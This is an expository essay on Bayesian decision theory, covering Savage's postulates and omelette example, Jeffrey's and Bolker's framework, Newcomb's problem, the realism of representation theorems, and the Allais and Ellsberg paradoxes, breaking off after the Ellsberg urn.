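# Bayesian Decision Theory as a Standard for Rational People and AI Agents

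## Expected utility and Savage's theorem

Bayesian decision theory is a mathematical theory of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. It describes an agent, such as a person, company or machine, by its probabilities and utilities. Probabilities measure how strongly the agent believes that the world is one way or another, and utilities measure how much it wants each possible outcome. According to the theory, a rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Economists model investors and buyers of insurance this way, and many philosophers take the theory as an account of rational choice. Some AI researchers expect sufficiently capable AI systems to behave as it describes.

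The probabilities here are subjective, meaning that they belong to a particular agent, and two reasonable agents with the same evidence may have different ones. Nobody can observe these probabilities directly. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage showed that one can derive both the probabilities and the utilities from the agent's preferences, provided that the preferences obey certain rules. Most later work builds on this result.

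### The omelette

In Savage's opening example, a cook making an omelette has already broken five good eggs into a bowl. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, must either be used now or wasted. The cook has three options and the egg is either good or rotten, so there are six possible results. Savage's table has no numbers, so the utilities in brackets are only an illustration.

| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
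| --- | --- | --- |
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette (100) | no omelette, five good eggs lost (0) |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (90) | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (70) |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg lost (75) | five-egg omelette (80) |

The columns are states: descriptions of the world that leave out nothing relevant to the decision. The cells are outcomes, and Savage counts as an outcome anything at all that may happen to the person. An act is a row, or more exactly a function f that attaches an outcome f(s) to each state s. With P for probability and U for utility, the expected utility of an act is

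EU(f) = P(s₁)·U(f(s₁)) + P(s₂)·U(f(s₂)) + … + P(sₙ)·U(f(sₙ)).

Write p for the probability that the egg is good. Then:

- the bowl has expected utility 100p;
- the saucer has 90p + 70(1 − p) = 70 + 20p;
- throwing the egg away has 75p + 80(1 − p) = 80 − 5p.

Throwing the egg away is best while p is below 0.4, where throwing it away and using the saucer both have an expected utility of 78. The saucer is then best until p reaches 0.875, where the saucer and the bowl both have an expected utility of 87.5. Above that, breaking the egg straight into the bowl is best. The saucer is not the best act in either column, so a cook who knew the state of the egg would never use it. It is best in the middle range only because it never turns out very badly.

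The zero and unit of the utilities are arbitrary. If the cook doubles every number in the table and adds ten, the switches still come at 0.4 and 0.875. But ratios of differences are meaningful. For example, the step from 0 to 70 is seven times the step from 90 to 100.

### Earlier ways to get the numbers

Frank Ramsey took up the measurement problem in 1926. He did not trust introspection, because people often have no feeling of conviction about the things they believe most firmly. In *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, Bradley (2004) reconstructs Ramsey's alternative, which starts with a proposition that the agent doesn't care about in itself, such as a coin landing heads. If the agent prefers sun to snow, but is indifferent between "sun if heads, snow if tails" and "snow if heads, sun if tails", then it must give heads a probability of one half. One can use this coin to find the midpoint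 in value between any two outcomes, and repeat this on the resulting intervals to build a utility scale. One can then use the scale to measure beliefs. If the agent is indifferent between Z for certain and a gamble that yields X if some proposition is true and Y if it is false, the probability of the proposition is (U(Z) − U(Y)) / (U(X) − U(Y)). Bradley stresses that Ramsey assumed that the agent maximizes expected utility and asked how, on that assumption, one could measure its beliefs.

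Bruno de Finetti used betting prices to measure a person's probabilities. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, explain the idea with a game in which John names a price for a ticket that pays $100 if some event happens, and Patrick then chooses whether to buy the ticket from John or sell it to him at that price. If John's probability for the event is 0.25, any price other than $25 exposes him to a bad deal. De Finetti and Ramsey both showed that an agent whose prices break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The method assumes that each dollar is worth the same to the agent, which is reasonable only for small stakes.

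In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern came at the problem from the other side, taking probabilities as given and deriving utilities. Their agent ranks lotteries, which yield outcomes with stated probabilities. The theorem has four axioms, for any lotteries p, q and r:

- **Completeness.** The agent prefers p to q, or q to p, or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
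- **Independence.** If the agent prefers p to q, it also prefers a lottery that gives p with probability α and r otherwise to one that gives q with probability α and r otherwise, for any α above zero. Likewise for indifference.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers p to q and q to r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture of them is worse than q.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function U on outcomes such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. U is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

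The exact wording of the continuity axiom matters. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof of the theorem, but its version of the axiom also covers the case where p and q are equally good. This version is too strong, because when q = p it requires some mixture of p and a worse lottery to be better than p itself, which contradicts independence. Only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy all of Li's axioms.

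Li gives the usual defence of transitivity, that cyclic preferences let others exploit the agent. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a cent to swap a fruit for one it prefers. It starts with the apple. It pays a cent to swap the apple for the cherry, another to swap the cherry for the banana, and another to swap the banana for the apple. It now has the apple it began with and three cents less. This is a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off for certain. The pump works on an agent that takes each offer without looking ahead to the next one. Savage rejected cycles for a reason unrelated to trade, which was that noticing one in his own preferences gave him the same discomfort as noticing that two of his beliefs contradicted each other. When he examined the three preferences,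 he always found that he no longer held at least one of them.

### Savage's postulates

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to gambles like roulette, where everyone agrees on the chances. A cook wondering whether an egg is rotten has no agreed probability to use. Savage wanted to derive both the probability and the utility from a ranking of acts alone, and he laid down seven postulates for that ranking.

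P1 requires preferences among acts to be complete and transitive. Savage recognized that people sometimes feel unable to compare two options even though they are not indifferent between them, but he guessed that a theory that allowed such cases would prove "a blind alley".

P2 is the sure-thing principle. An event is a set of states. Let B be an event and let f, g, f′ and g′ be acts such that

1. in every state outside B, f(s) = g(s) and f′(s) = g′(s);
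2. in every state in B, f(s) = f′(s) and g(s) = g′(s).

Then if the agent does not prefer f to g, it does not prefer f′ to g′.

Pawitan and Lee illustrate this with a race between horses A, B and C. One ticket pays $100 if A wins, and another pays $100 if B wins. If both tickets are changed to pay a further $100 if C wins, the agent should still prefer whichever ticket it preferred before, because the addition is the same for both. Savage's own example is a businessman who would buy a property if the Republican were going to win the next election, would also buy it if the Democrat were, and concludes that he should buy without waiting to find out. The story is persuasive, but Pawitan and Lee point out that it contains only two acts, whereas P2 involves four, and that it better fits the weaker principle that an act is better overall if it is better in every state. The story therefore makes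 P2 seem more plausible than it should, and P2 is the postulate that people most famously violate.

The other five are easier to put in words.

- **P3.** Learning that some event has happened never changes which of two outcomes the agent prefers. (This leaves aside events that the agent treats as practically impossible.)
- **P4.** Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.
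- **P5.** There are at least two outcomes between which the agent is not indifferent.
- **P6.** If the agent prefers one act to another, one can divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing the outcome of either act on any one of them, to anything at all, leaves the preference as it was.
- **P7.** If the agent does not prefer f to any of the outcomes that g might yield, it does not prefer f to g, and the same holds with the preferences reversed.

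P7 matters only when an act can have infinitely many outcomes. As Pawitan and Lee report, Lorenz Hartmann proved in 2020 that P7 makes P3 redundant.

### From preferences to numbers

The proof begins by using bets to define which of two events an agent considers more likely. Savage imagines a person about to crack two eggs, one brown and one white. An experimenter asks the person to name one egg and offers a dollar if it is good. The experimenter will also replace both eggs with good ones regardless of the choice, so the person's interest in breakfast does not affect the bet. If the person names the brown egg, it is natural to say that they think it more likely to be good. In general, event A is at least as likely as event B for an agent who does not prefer a prize on B to the same prize on A. P4 ensures that the size of the prize does not change the answer. P1 makes the result a complete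 ranking of events. P2 ensures that if a third event overlaps with neither A nor B, adding it to both does not change their order, which must be true of any probability.

A ranking does not yet give numerical probabilities, and one with these properties may fit no probability at all, as Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959. Savage's P6 rules out such rankings. Suppose the agent thinks C more likely than B. Savage suggests tossing a coin, which need not be fair, many times. With enough tosses, any particular sequence of heads and tails is so improbable that the agent would still rather bet on C than on "B or that sequence". Using P6, Savage proves that, for any positive whole number n, one can divide the states into 2ⁿ events that the agent finds practically equal in likelihood.

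Denti (2015), in *Subjective Expected Utility*, gives a compact version of the next step, which uses these equal events to measure the probability of any event B. If the states are divided into eight equal events, and the agent would rather bet on B than on any five of them but would rather bet on six of them than on B, then the probability of B lies between 5/8 and 6/8. With 1,024 equal events, the interval is less than a thousandth wide. The limit of this process is the probability of B, and it is unique because any other number would eventually fall outside the interval. This method requires infinitely many states. The omelette problem has only two, so Savage's theorem does not strictly apply to it until someone adds a coin that the cook could toss indefinitely.

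Once events have probabilities, every act with finitely many outcomes defines a lottery over those outcomes. Savage proves that the agent is indifferent between any two acts that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities, whichever states produce them. Any such lottery can also be produced by some act, because one can divide the states into events of any probabilities. The agent's ranking of acts is therefore also a ranking of lotteries. One can show that this ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, using P2 to establish independence, and their theorem then gives the utilities.

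The numbers in the omelette table could be set this way. We can assign 100 to the six-egg omelette and 0 to having no omelette and five ruined eggs. The five-egg omelette with a saucer to wash gets 70 if the cook is indifferent between having it for certain and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of the six-egg omelette and a 0.3 chance of the ruined eggs.

So an agent whose preferences satisfy P1 to P7 ranks acts by expected utility, with exactly one probability function and a utility function that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. The postulates also imply that utility is bounded above and below. Savage left this open in 1954 and was surprised when he and Peter Fishburn later found that it followed. An agent that satisfies the postulates cannot, for instance, treat salvation as infinitely good, as Pascal did.

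### Acts that nobody could perform

Some of the acts in this proof are very odd. Savage defines a preference between two outcomes as a preference between two constant acts, each of which yields one of the outcomes in every state. He counts any function from states to outcomes as an act, so constant acts are always included. In the omelette example, one of them produces a plain six-egg omelette even when the sixth egg is rotten. No cook can do that, and it isn't clear why a rational cook should have preferences about it, yet P1 requires the cook to rank it. One can prove a version of the theorem without constant acts, but that version leaves out some of the infinite cases that Savage's covers.

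Describing the outcomes more carefully makes constant acts less plausible. Savage considers someone who must buy either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic, and who would change their mind on learning that the picnic was nowhere near water. That looks like a violation of P3. Savage replies that owning a bathing suit is not really an outcome. The outcomes are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach fiddling with a new racket while the friends swim, and their value doesn't change with the location. This answers the objection, but a constant act has the same outcome in every state, so one such act must deliver a refreshing swim even at a picnic with no water. Bradley (2015) points out in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* that each of Savage's conditions on states and outcomes is easy to meet alone, by choosing the right description, but that it is very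 hard to meet them all at once.

### State-dependent utility

A deeper problem remains even if one grants the constant acts. The proof assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Without that assumption, the same preferences fit many different probabilities.

A cook thinks the egg is good with probability 0.8. With the utilities above, the bowl has expected utility 80, the saucer 72 + 14 = 86, and throwing the egg away 60 + 16 = 76. We can multiply the probability of "good" by 0.625 and divide every utility in that column by 0.625, then do the same for "rotten" with 2.5.

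| Act | Good (probability 0.5) | Rotten (probability 0.5) | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bowl | 160 | 0 | 80 |
| Saucer | 144 | 28 | 86 |
| Throw away | 120 | 32 | 76 |

Every expected utility stays the same. This holds for any positive factors that keep the probabilities adding up to 1, and for every act, including the impossible ones, because expected utility depends only on the products of probability and utility. A cook who is 80 percent sure the egg is good can therefore make all the same choices as a cook who is completely unsure.

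The unsure cook values a six-egg omelette at 160 if the egg is good and at 40 if it is rotten, and Savage's postulates allow this. P3 requires only that the order of outcomes stay the same from state to state, and dividing a whole column by a positive number preserves the order. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, work within Savage's framework and give axioms for preferences whose utilities vary with the event, but the resulting probabilities are not unique. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* states the conclusion most bluntly: even if an agent has beliefs that a probability could measure and its choices fit expected utility theory perfectly, the claim that Savage's probabilities measure those beliefs is untestable.

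Health insurance gives a more realistic example than eggs. Bradley discusses a person deciding whether to buy it. Money may be worth more to them in sickness, because there are services to pay for, or less, because there is less to enjoy. Suppose the person puts the probability of falling ill at 0.2, and a dollar is worth twice as much to them when they are ill. In their choices between bets, illness then has a weight of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and health a weight of 0.8. An observer who assumed that a dollar is worth the same to them in every state would infer a probability of illness of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or one third.

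The standard reply is that state-independent utility is a convention. Of all the pairs of probability and utility that fit the preferences, we use the only one that gives each outcome the same utility in every state. This choice doesn't affect what the agent should do, because all the pairs lead to the same acts.

I think this succeeds as a defence of the theory as a guide to choice, but it means the probability is no longer evidence of what the agent believes. An observer who follows the convention cannot tell a person who expects to fall ill from a person who would badly need the money if they did, although only the first has a belief that a doctor could correct. The probability is also unique only relative to what one counts as the same outcome. Suppose an agent is indifferent between $100 if prices double and $100 if they stay the same. In dollars, the prizes are equal, so the probability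 of doubling is one half. In loaves of bread, at a dollar a loaf today, the prizes are 50 loaves and 100 loaves, so if each loaf is worth the same to the agent, the probability is two thirds.

### Small worlds

Savage knew that no one could apply the theory to everything at once. Taken literally, it requires a person to make a single decision by listing every possible plan for the rest of their life, working out what each would lead to in every possible state of the universe, and picking one. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and said that people cannot even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. The theory is for small worlds, simplified problems such as the omelette, in which a few states and outcomes represent all the rest. He could give no general rule for choosing a small world and thought the choice was a matter of judgment and experience.

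A small world leaves things out, and what it leaves out can distort the numbers. Savage's example is a man named Jones who is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. These look like three definite outcomes. But the convertible is worth much more if Jones manages to take a long holiday somewhere warm, and the money is worth much more if someone in the family falls ill. Each small-world outcome is really an uncertain act in the larger world. Savage asked what happens when an agent satisfies all seven postulates within a small world of this kind, and found that the probability one derives there can be wrong. If h is the better of two prizes and g the worse, the small-world probability of an event B is

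Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g),

where P is the agent's probability in the larger world, E(h − g) is the average advantage in utility of h over g, and E(h − g | B) is that average when B happens. Q equals P only if the prize is worth as much, on average, when B happens as it is overall. For the person considering health insurance, the formula gives 0.2 × 2/1.2, which is the same mistaken one third.

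Savage thought the chance of being misled in this way "remote", but admitted that he had no usable test for it and that this was "ground for caution". For some events the danger is slight. The number on a ticket drawn from a drum doesn't affect anyone's life outside the lottery, so a thousand dollars is worth the same whichever number comes up. But illness, unemployment and war change what money and most other prizes are worth, and no random device like the drum gives us their probabilities.

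## Jeffrey's evidential theory and what the theorems show about an agent

Savage's theory requires the agent to rank acts that nobody could perform. It also requires states that the agent's own acts don't influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who treats "I pass the exam" and "I fail" as the states. Studying is a waste of effort if the student is going to pass or fail anyway, so not studying looks better in both states. This reasoning fails because studying makes passing more likely.

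Savage could handle the case by using different states, such as "I would pass only if I studied". But choosing them requires already knowing which states the agent believes are independent of its acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls this a serious problem, because Savage meant to derive the agent's beliefs from its preferences. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided both requirements in *The Logic of Decision* (1965).

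### Desirability

Jeffrey's theory has only one kind of object, the proposition, which is anything that can be true or false. "It rains tomorrow", "I study" and "I pass" are all propositions, and the agent gives each one a probability and a desirability. Desirability is Jeffrey's version of utility, and one can think of it as how much the agent would welcome the news that the proposition is true. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true.

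One rule connects the two numbers. If X and Y are incompatible, then

Des(X or Y) = [P(X)·Des(X) + P(Y)·Des(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

Suppose X and Y can't both be true, X has probability 0.2 and desirability 10, and Y has probability 0.3 and desirability 5. Then "X or Y" has desirability (0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 5)/0.5 = 7. We divide by 0.5 because learning that X or Y is true rules out everything else, which raises the probability of X to 0.4 and Y to 0.6.

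To evaluate an act A, the agent applies the rule to the different ways in which A could turn out:

Des(A) = P(S₁ | A)·Des(A and S₁) + … + P(Sₙ | A)·Des(A and Sₙ),

where P(S | A) is the probability of S given A. Suppose the student values passing at 100 and the effort of studying at −10, and has a 0.9 chance of passing with study and 0.4 without. Studying then has desirability 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80, and not studying has 40. Passing and failing now work perfectly well as the possibilities.

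It also doesn't matter how finely the agent divides the propositions. Multiplying each proposition's probability by its desirability gives 2 for X and 1.5 for Y. When one joins incompatible propositions, these products add, and the desirability of the whole is the total product divided by the total probability. Suppose the agent splits X into a part with probability 0.05 and desirability 16 and a part with probability 0.15 and desirability 8. The products are 0.8 and 1.2, which still add up to 2, so "X or Y" still has desirability 7. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, argues that every reasonable theory of choice must have this property, known as partition invariance. Without it, two accurate descriptions of the same problem could recommend different acts.

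### Bolker's theorem

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the counterpart of Savage's theorem for Jeffrey's theory. Bolker (1967) explained its meaning for decision theory in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*. The agent ranks all the propositions it considers possible. There must be infinitely many, since each must divide into more specific ones, for example by adding how some coin lands. The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfy two further axioms.

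- **Averaging.** If X and Y are incompatible and the agent prefers X to Y, then it prefers X to "X or Y", and "X or Y" to Y. If it is indifferent between X and Y, it is also indifferent between each of them and "X or Y".
- **Impartiality.** Suppose X and Y are incompatible and the agent is indifferent between them. Take some Z, incompatible with both and either better or worse than they are. If the agent is indifferent between "X or Z" and "Y or Z", it must remain so when any other such proposition replaces Z.

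Averaging is easy to accept. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, illustrates it with someone who prefers visiting the Museum of Jurassic Technology to visiting the Getty Museum. For this person, visiting one or the other without knowing which should rank between the two.

The impartiality axiom uses a test for equal probability. Let X and Y both have desirability 5, and let Z have desirability 10 and probability 0.2. If X has probability 0.2, "X or Z" has desirability 7.5. If Y has probability 0.3, "Y or Z" has desirability 7, because the more probable Y lowers the average more. The agent is indifferent between them only if X and Y are equally probable, and the axiom requires the test to give the same result for every Z. This is reasonable for an agent that already has probabilities, but it is hard to see why any other agent should obey it.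 Jeffrey admitted as much: "The axiom is there because we need it". In *The Logic of Decision*, a talk named after Jeffrey's book, Bolker (1998) compared the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate and called it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles".

Bolker's theorem is that if a ranking satisfies these axioms, there are a probability function and a desirability function, related by Jeffrey's rule, such that the agent prefers X to Y exactly when X has the higher desirability. But there may be many such pairs. Here are two for someone planning a picnic.

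| | Sun | Rain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability, first version | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Desirability, first version | 6 | −4 |
| Probability, second version | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Desirability, second version | 3.75 | −6.67 |

The second version comes from the first by multiplying the probability of every proposition, however specific, by one plus a tenth of its original desirability, and dividing its desirability by the same number. That number is 1.6 for sun and 0.6 for rain. The products of probability and desirability don't change, so Jeffrey's rule still holds. The order of desirabilities doesn't change either, as long as none of the original ones is −10 or lower. The two versions therefore fit exactly the same preferences, although rain is more likely than sun in one and less likely in the other.

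Savage's theorem excludes such alternatives because the agent ranks every assignment of prizes to states and because, by convention, a prize has the same utility in every state. Jeffrey's agent ranks only propositions it thinks possible, and getting a dollar when it is sunny and getting a dollar when it is rainy are different propositions, so their utilities can differ.

There are three ways to restore uniqueness. The first is to assume that desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. Any rescaling like the one above would then give some proposition a negative probability, so only the original probabilities remain. James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, adds axioms about which propositions the agent considers more probable than others, and so treats belief as separate from preference. Richard Bradley has the agent also rank conditional propositions of the form "if X, then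 Y". Economists have mostly ignored Jeffrey's theory, perhaps because many of them distrust talk of beliefs that choices cannot reveal. Joyce does not consider the lack of uniqueness a defect, because he never expected reasonable conditions on preferences to determine a person's beliefs.

### Newcomb's problem

A different objection concerns Jeffrey's use of P(S | A), which measures how strongly an act is evidence for a state, whether or not the act helps cause the state. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard example in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Before the agent chooses, a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time puts the million in the opaque box if it predicts that the agent will take only that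 box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

| | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | nothing |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If utility equals dollars, Jeffrey's formula gives 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 for one box. For two boxes it gives 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the highest desirability, which here is taking one box.

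Causal decision theorists recommend taking both boxes, because the predictor has already acted and the agent can no longer change what is in the opaque box. Whatever it contains, taking both yields $1,000 more. David Lewis formalized this argument by treating states as complete hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend on its acts. The agent weights each hypothesis by its probability, without conditioning on the act. If x is the probability that the opaque box contains the million, taking only that box is worth 1,000,000x and taking both is worth 1,000,000x + 1,000, which is more for every x.

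The case for causal decision theory is most persuasive in medical versions of the problem. Suppose a gene causes both migraines and a love of chocolate, and chocolate itself is harmless. Eating chocolate is then evidence that one has the gene, so Jeffrey's formula may rank it below abstaining, even though abstaining would not prevent migraines.

Defenders of taking one box reply that people who do so end up much richer. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that this does not vindicate evidential theory because its success does not carry over to other problems. Causal theorists say that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They can agree that someone who expects to face the predictor should cultivate a disposition to take one box, and still hold that taking one box is irrational when the time comes. But the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*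 points out that they must also accept that a rational agent sometimes chooses an act it finds less desirable than another it could have chosen.

Ellery Eells argued that evidential theory recommends two boxes after all. The predictor presumably relies on the agent's beliefs and desires, and an agent that already knows them learns nothing more about the prediction by choosing. Critics answer that some agents lack this self-knowledge. Huttegger argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that some processes of deliberation break the link between choice and prediction, though they may fail to if the predictor knows more than the agent about how the agent decides.

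Jeffrey's own answer was to require decisions to be ratifiable. An agent should choose an act that would still look best given the probabilities it would have after deciding on that act. Suppose the agent has decided on one box and is therefore 99 percent sure that the million is there. Actually taking one box is then worth $990,000, but taking both would be worth $991,000, so the decision is not ratifiable. If the agent has instead decided on both boxes, it is only 1 percent sure that the million is there. Taking both is then worth $11,000 and taking one would be worth $10,000, so this decision is ratifiable.

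This gives the causal theorist's answer but creates some difficulty for Jeffrey's theory. The calculation assumes that once the agent has decided, the act gives no further evidence about the prediction. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, observes that one can define ratifiability in Jeffrey's framework only by bringing back Savage's distinction between acts and states. Jeffrey conceded in 2004 that ratifiability does not make the two theories agree in every case. Sometimes no simple option is ratifiable. In one example, a man must spend the night in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, a good predictor of what people will do, will be waiting in the city where it expects him to go. Whichever city he decides on, he has reason to wish he had decided on the other.

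In 1999 Joyce proved a representation theorem that covers both evidential and causal decision theory. It uses the probability of a state on the supposition that the agent performs an act. On the evidential reading, this is the ordinary conditional probability. On the causal reading, the agent moves the probability of each possible world in which it doesn't perform the act to the most similar worlds in which it does. In Newcomb's problem, the most similar worlds have the same amount of money in the opaque box, so the causal reading favours taking both boxes.

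Joyce still thinks that causal theory needs Jeffrey's as its basis, partly because Jeffrey's is partition invariant, meaning that an act's value doesn't depend on how the states are divided. Suppose the states in Newcomb's problem are "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", with unconditional probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. Lewis's formula then gives 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking two, so it favors one box, although Lewis recommends two. Lewis had to rule out such states. Joyce removes this restriction by using a Jeffrey-style average to evaluate each combination of act and state.

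### An agent that is part of the world

Newcomb's problem involves an agent whose choices are evidence about the world. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* argues that Jeffrey's framework suits such agents better than Savage's, whichever rule they use to choose. The argument begins by deriving two requirements from the idea that an agent is itself a physical system in the world it reasons about.

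The first requirement is richness, meaning that the theory should cover every proposition the agent can consider, including those about itself. Savage's agent has no probability for "I will choose this act", because acts are not events. Jeffrey's agent has one, and it can also have one for "I will be 80 percent confident of rain at noon". The second requirement is austerity, meaning that the theory should not make the agent rank anything it is certain cannot happen. Savage's agent must rank an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. In Jeffrey's framework, an agent that considers this combination impossible leaves it out.

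Some philosophers see richness as a mistake. Isaac Levi held that an agent cannot predict its own act while deliberating about it. Joyce replied that a deliberating agent may well have beliefs about what it will do, though bets are a bad way to measure them, since betting on an act gives the agent a reason to perform it. Austerity also has a difficulty. An agent that became certain of taking one box would give "I take both boxes" a probability of zero. The conditional probabilities for taking both would then be undefined, and the option would drop out of the ranking just when the agent might want to reconsider. The essay does not present the framework as a complete account of agents within the world, and one of its authors thinks the framework needs an addition to represent how an agent comes to see something as under its control.

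### Do the theorems reveal beliefs?

Savage's, Bolker's and Joyce's theorems all show that an agent with suitable preferences can be described by a certain formula. Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that the same preferences also fit other formulas, in which the degrees of belief break the laws of probability. For example, suppose the cook thinks an egg is good with probability 0.8 and values the two results of using the saucer at 90 and 70. We could instead describe the cook's degrees of belief with the squares of the probabilities, 0.64 for good and 0.04 for rotten. These add up to 0.68, so they are not probabilities. But if the cook weights each utility by the square root of the degree of belief, the saucer still gets 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86, and every other act also keeps its value. So we cannot tell from the preferences which set of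 numbers is in the cook's head.

One might reply that squaring the numbers only changes the notation, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The central issue in the draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* is whether the alternatives describe different psychologies or the same one in different terms. If they differ only in notation, Zynda's examples are harmless, but the claim that an agent's beliefs obey the laws of probability is also weaker than it seemed.

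The numbers can also be wrong for the simpler reason that a person is confused about betting. Someone may believe, from the evidence of past tosses, that a coin has a 40 percent probability of landing heads, but choose among bets as if the probability were 60 percent. A theorem applied to those bets will give a probability of 60 percent. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, conclude that the theorems neither define degrees of belief and utilities nor show that a rational agent must have probabilities and maximize expected utility.

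The usual defence is an inference to the best explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* grants that the theorem leaves other readings open, but suggests that if a person's preferences fit expected utility, the best explanation is that the person has roughly the corresponding beliefs and desires. This is a fair answer to the squared probabilities, which need a more complicated rule to reach the same result. It helps less with the picnic, where both versions use Jeffrey's formula and are equally complicated. The theorem can't show which version matches the person's beliefs, so one would need evidence beyond the preferences, such as which weather forecast the person had read.

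### Any behaviour maximizes something

Whether the theorems exclude an agent can depend on how one describes the outcomes. This is true even of one agent they seem to exclude, the one with cyclic preferences that pays for a series of swaps and ends up with the fruit it started with.

An agent can look like the victim of a money pump even though its preferences contain no cycle. Suppose it has an apple and pays a cent for each of three swaps: the apple for a banana at noon, the banana for a carrot at one o'clock, and the carrot for an apple at two. Suppose also that it values a banana only between noon and one, a carrot only between one and two, and an apple only between two and three. Each is worth 1 during its hour, and each cent is worth 0.01. The agent does as well as it can by making all three swaps, which is worth 2.97, while keeping the apple throughout is worth 1.

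Any behaviour can be represented as maximizing expected utility in the same way, by treating the entire history of the world as the outcome and assigning utility 1 to histories in which the agent does what it actually does and 0 to all others. A LessWrong comment, *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments and this*, makes this point about agents that act over time, but it also holds for a rock that lies still. Expected utility theory therefore rules out no behaviour when outcomes are described this way. This is why Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, requires any prediction that AI systems will behave like maximizers to be informative about what they will do.

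Some philosophers accept this and treat the theory as a way of organizing an agent's beliefs and desires, not as grounds for condemning any of them. Others, such as John Broome, have argued for limits on which outcomes an agent may reasonably distinguish. One can also look for the simplest utilities that fit the agent's choices as a whole, then test that description against further choices. An agent that values a banana only between noon and one will not pay to swap an apple for a banana at two o'clock, while an agent with truly cyclic preferences will pay at any hour. The test is informative only if the observer settles how to describe the outcomes before making the offer, because a utility function over entire histories will fit either response.

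## Allais, Ellsberg and the rationalist defence of the axioms

If we count only amounts of money as outcomes, many people's choices systematically violate Savage's postulates. The economist Maurice Allais published the first famous example in 1953, in which no utilities fit the choices many people make. The economist Daniel Ellsberg published another in 1961, in which no probabilities fit their choices.

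### Allais's tickets

An organizer draws one of 100 numbered lottery tickets at random. People choose first between gambles 1 and 2, then between gambles 3 and 4.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

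Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, because they don't want to risk a certain million. They also prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3, because the chances of winning are nearly the same and the prize is five times as large. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of the three prizes. For an expected utility maximizer, the first preference means that

u₁ > 0.01u₀ + 0.10u₅ + 0.89u₁, so 0.11u₁ > 0.01u₀ + 0.10u₅.

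The second means that

0.90u₀ + 0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀, so 0.01u₀ + 0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁.

These contradict each other whatever the utilities are, so ordinary caution about money cannot explain the pattern. An expected utility maximizer cautious enough to choose gamble 1 would also choose gamble 3. The two pairs of gambles differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay. Within each pair, both gambles pay the same on those tickets, so under the sure-thing principle the tickets should not affect the choice.

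### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg's urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are either black or yellow, in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer "red" to "black", and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Both times they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know, first one third and then two thirds. The first preference implies that P(red) > P(black). The second implies that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and so P(black) > P(red).

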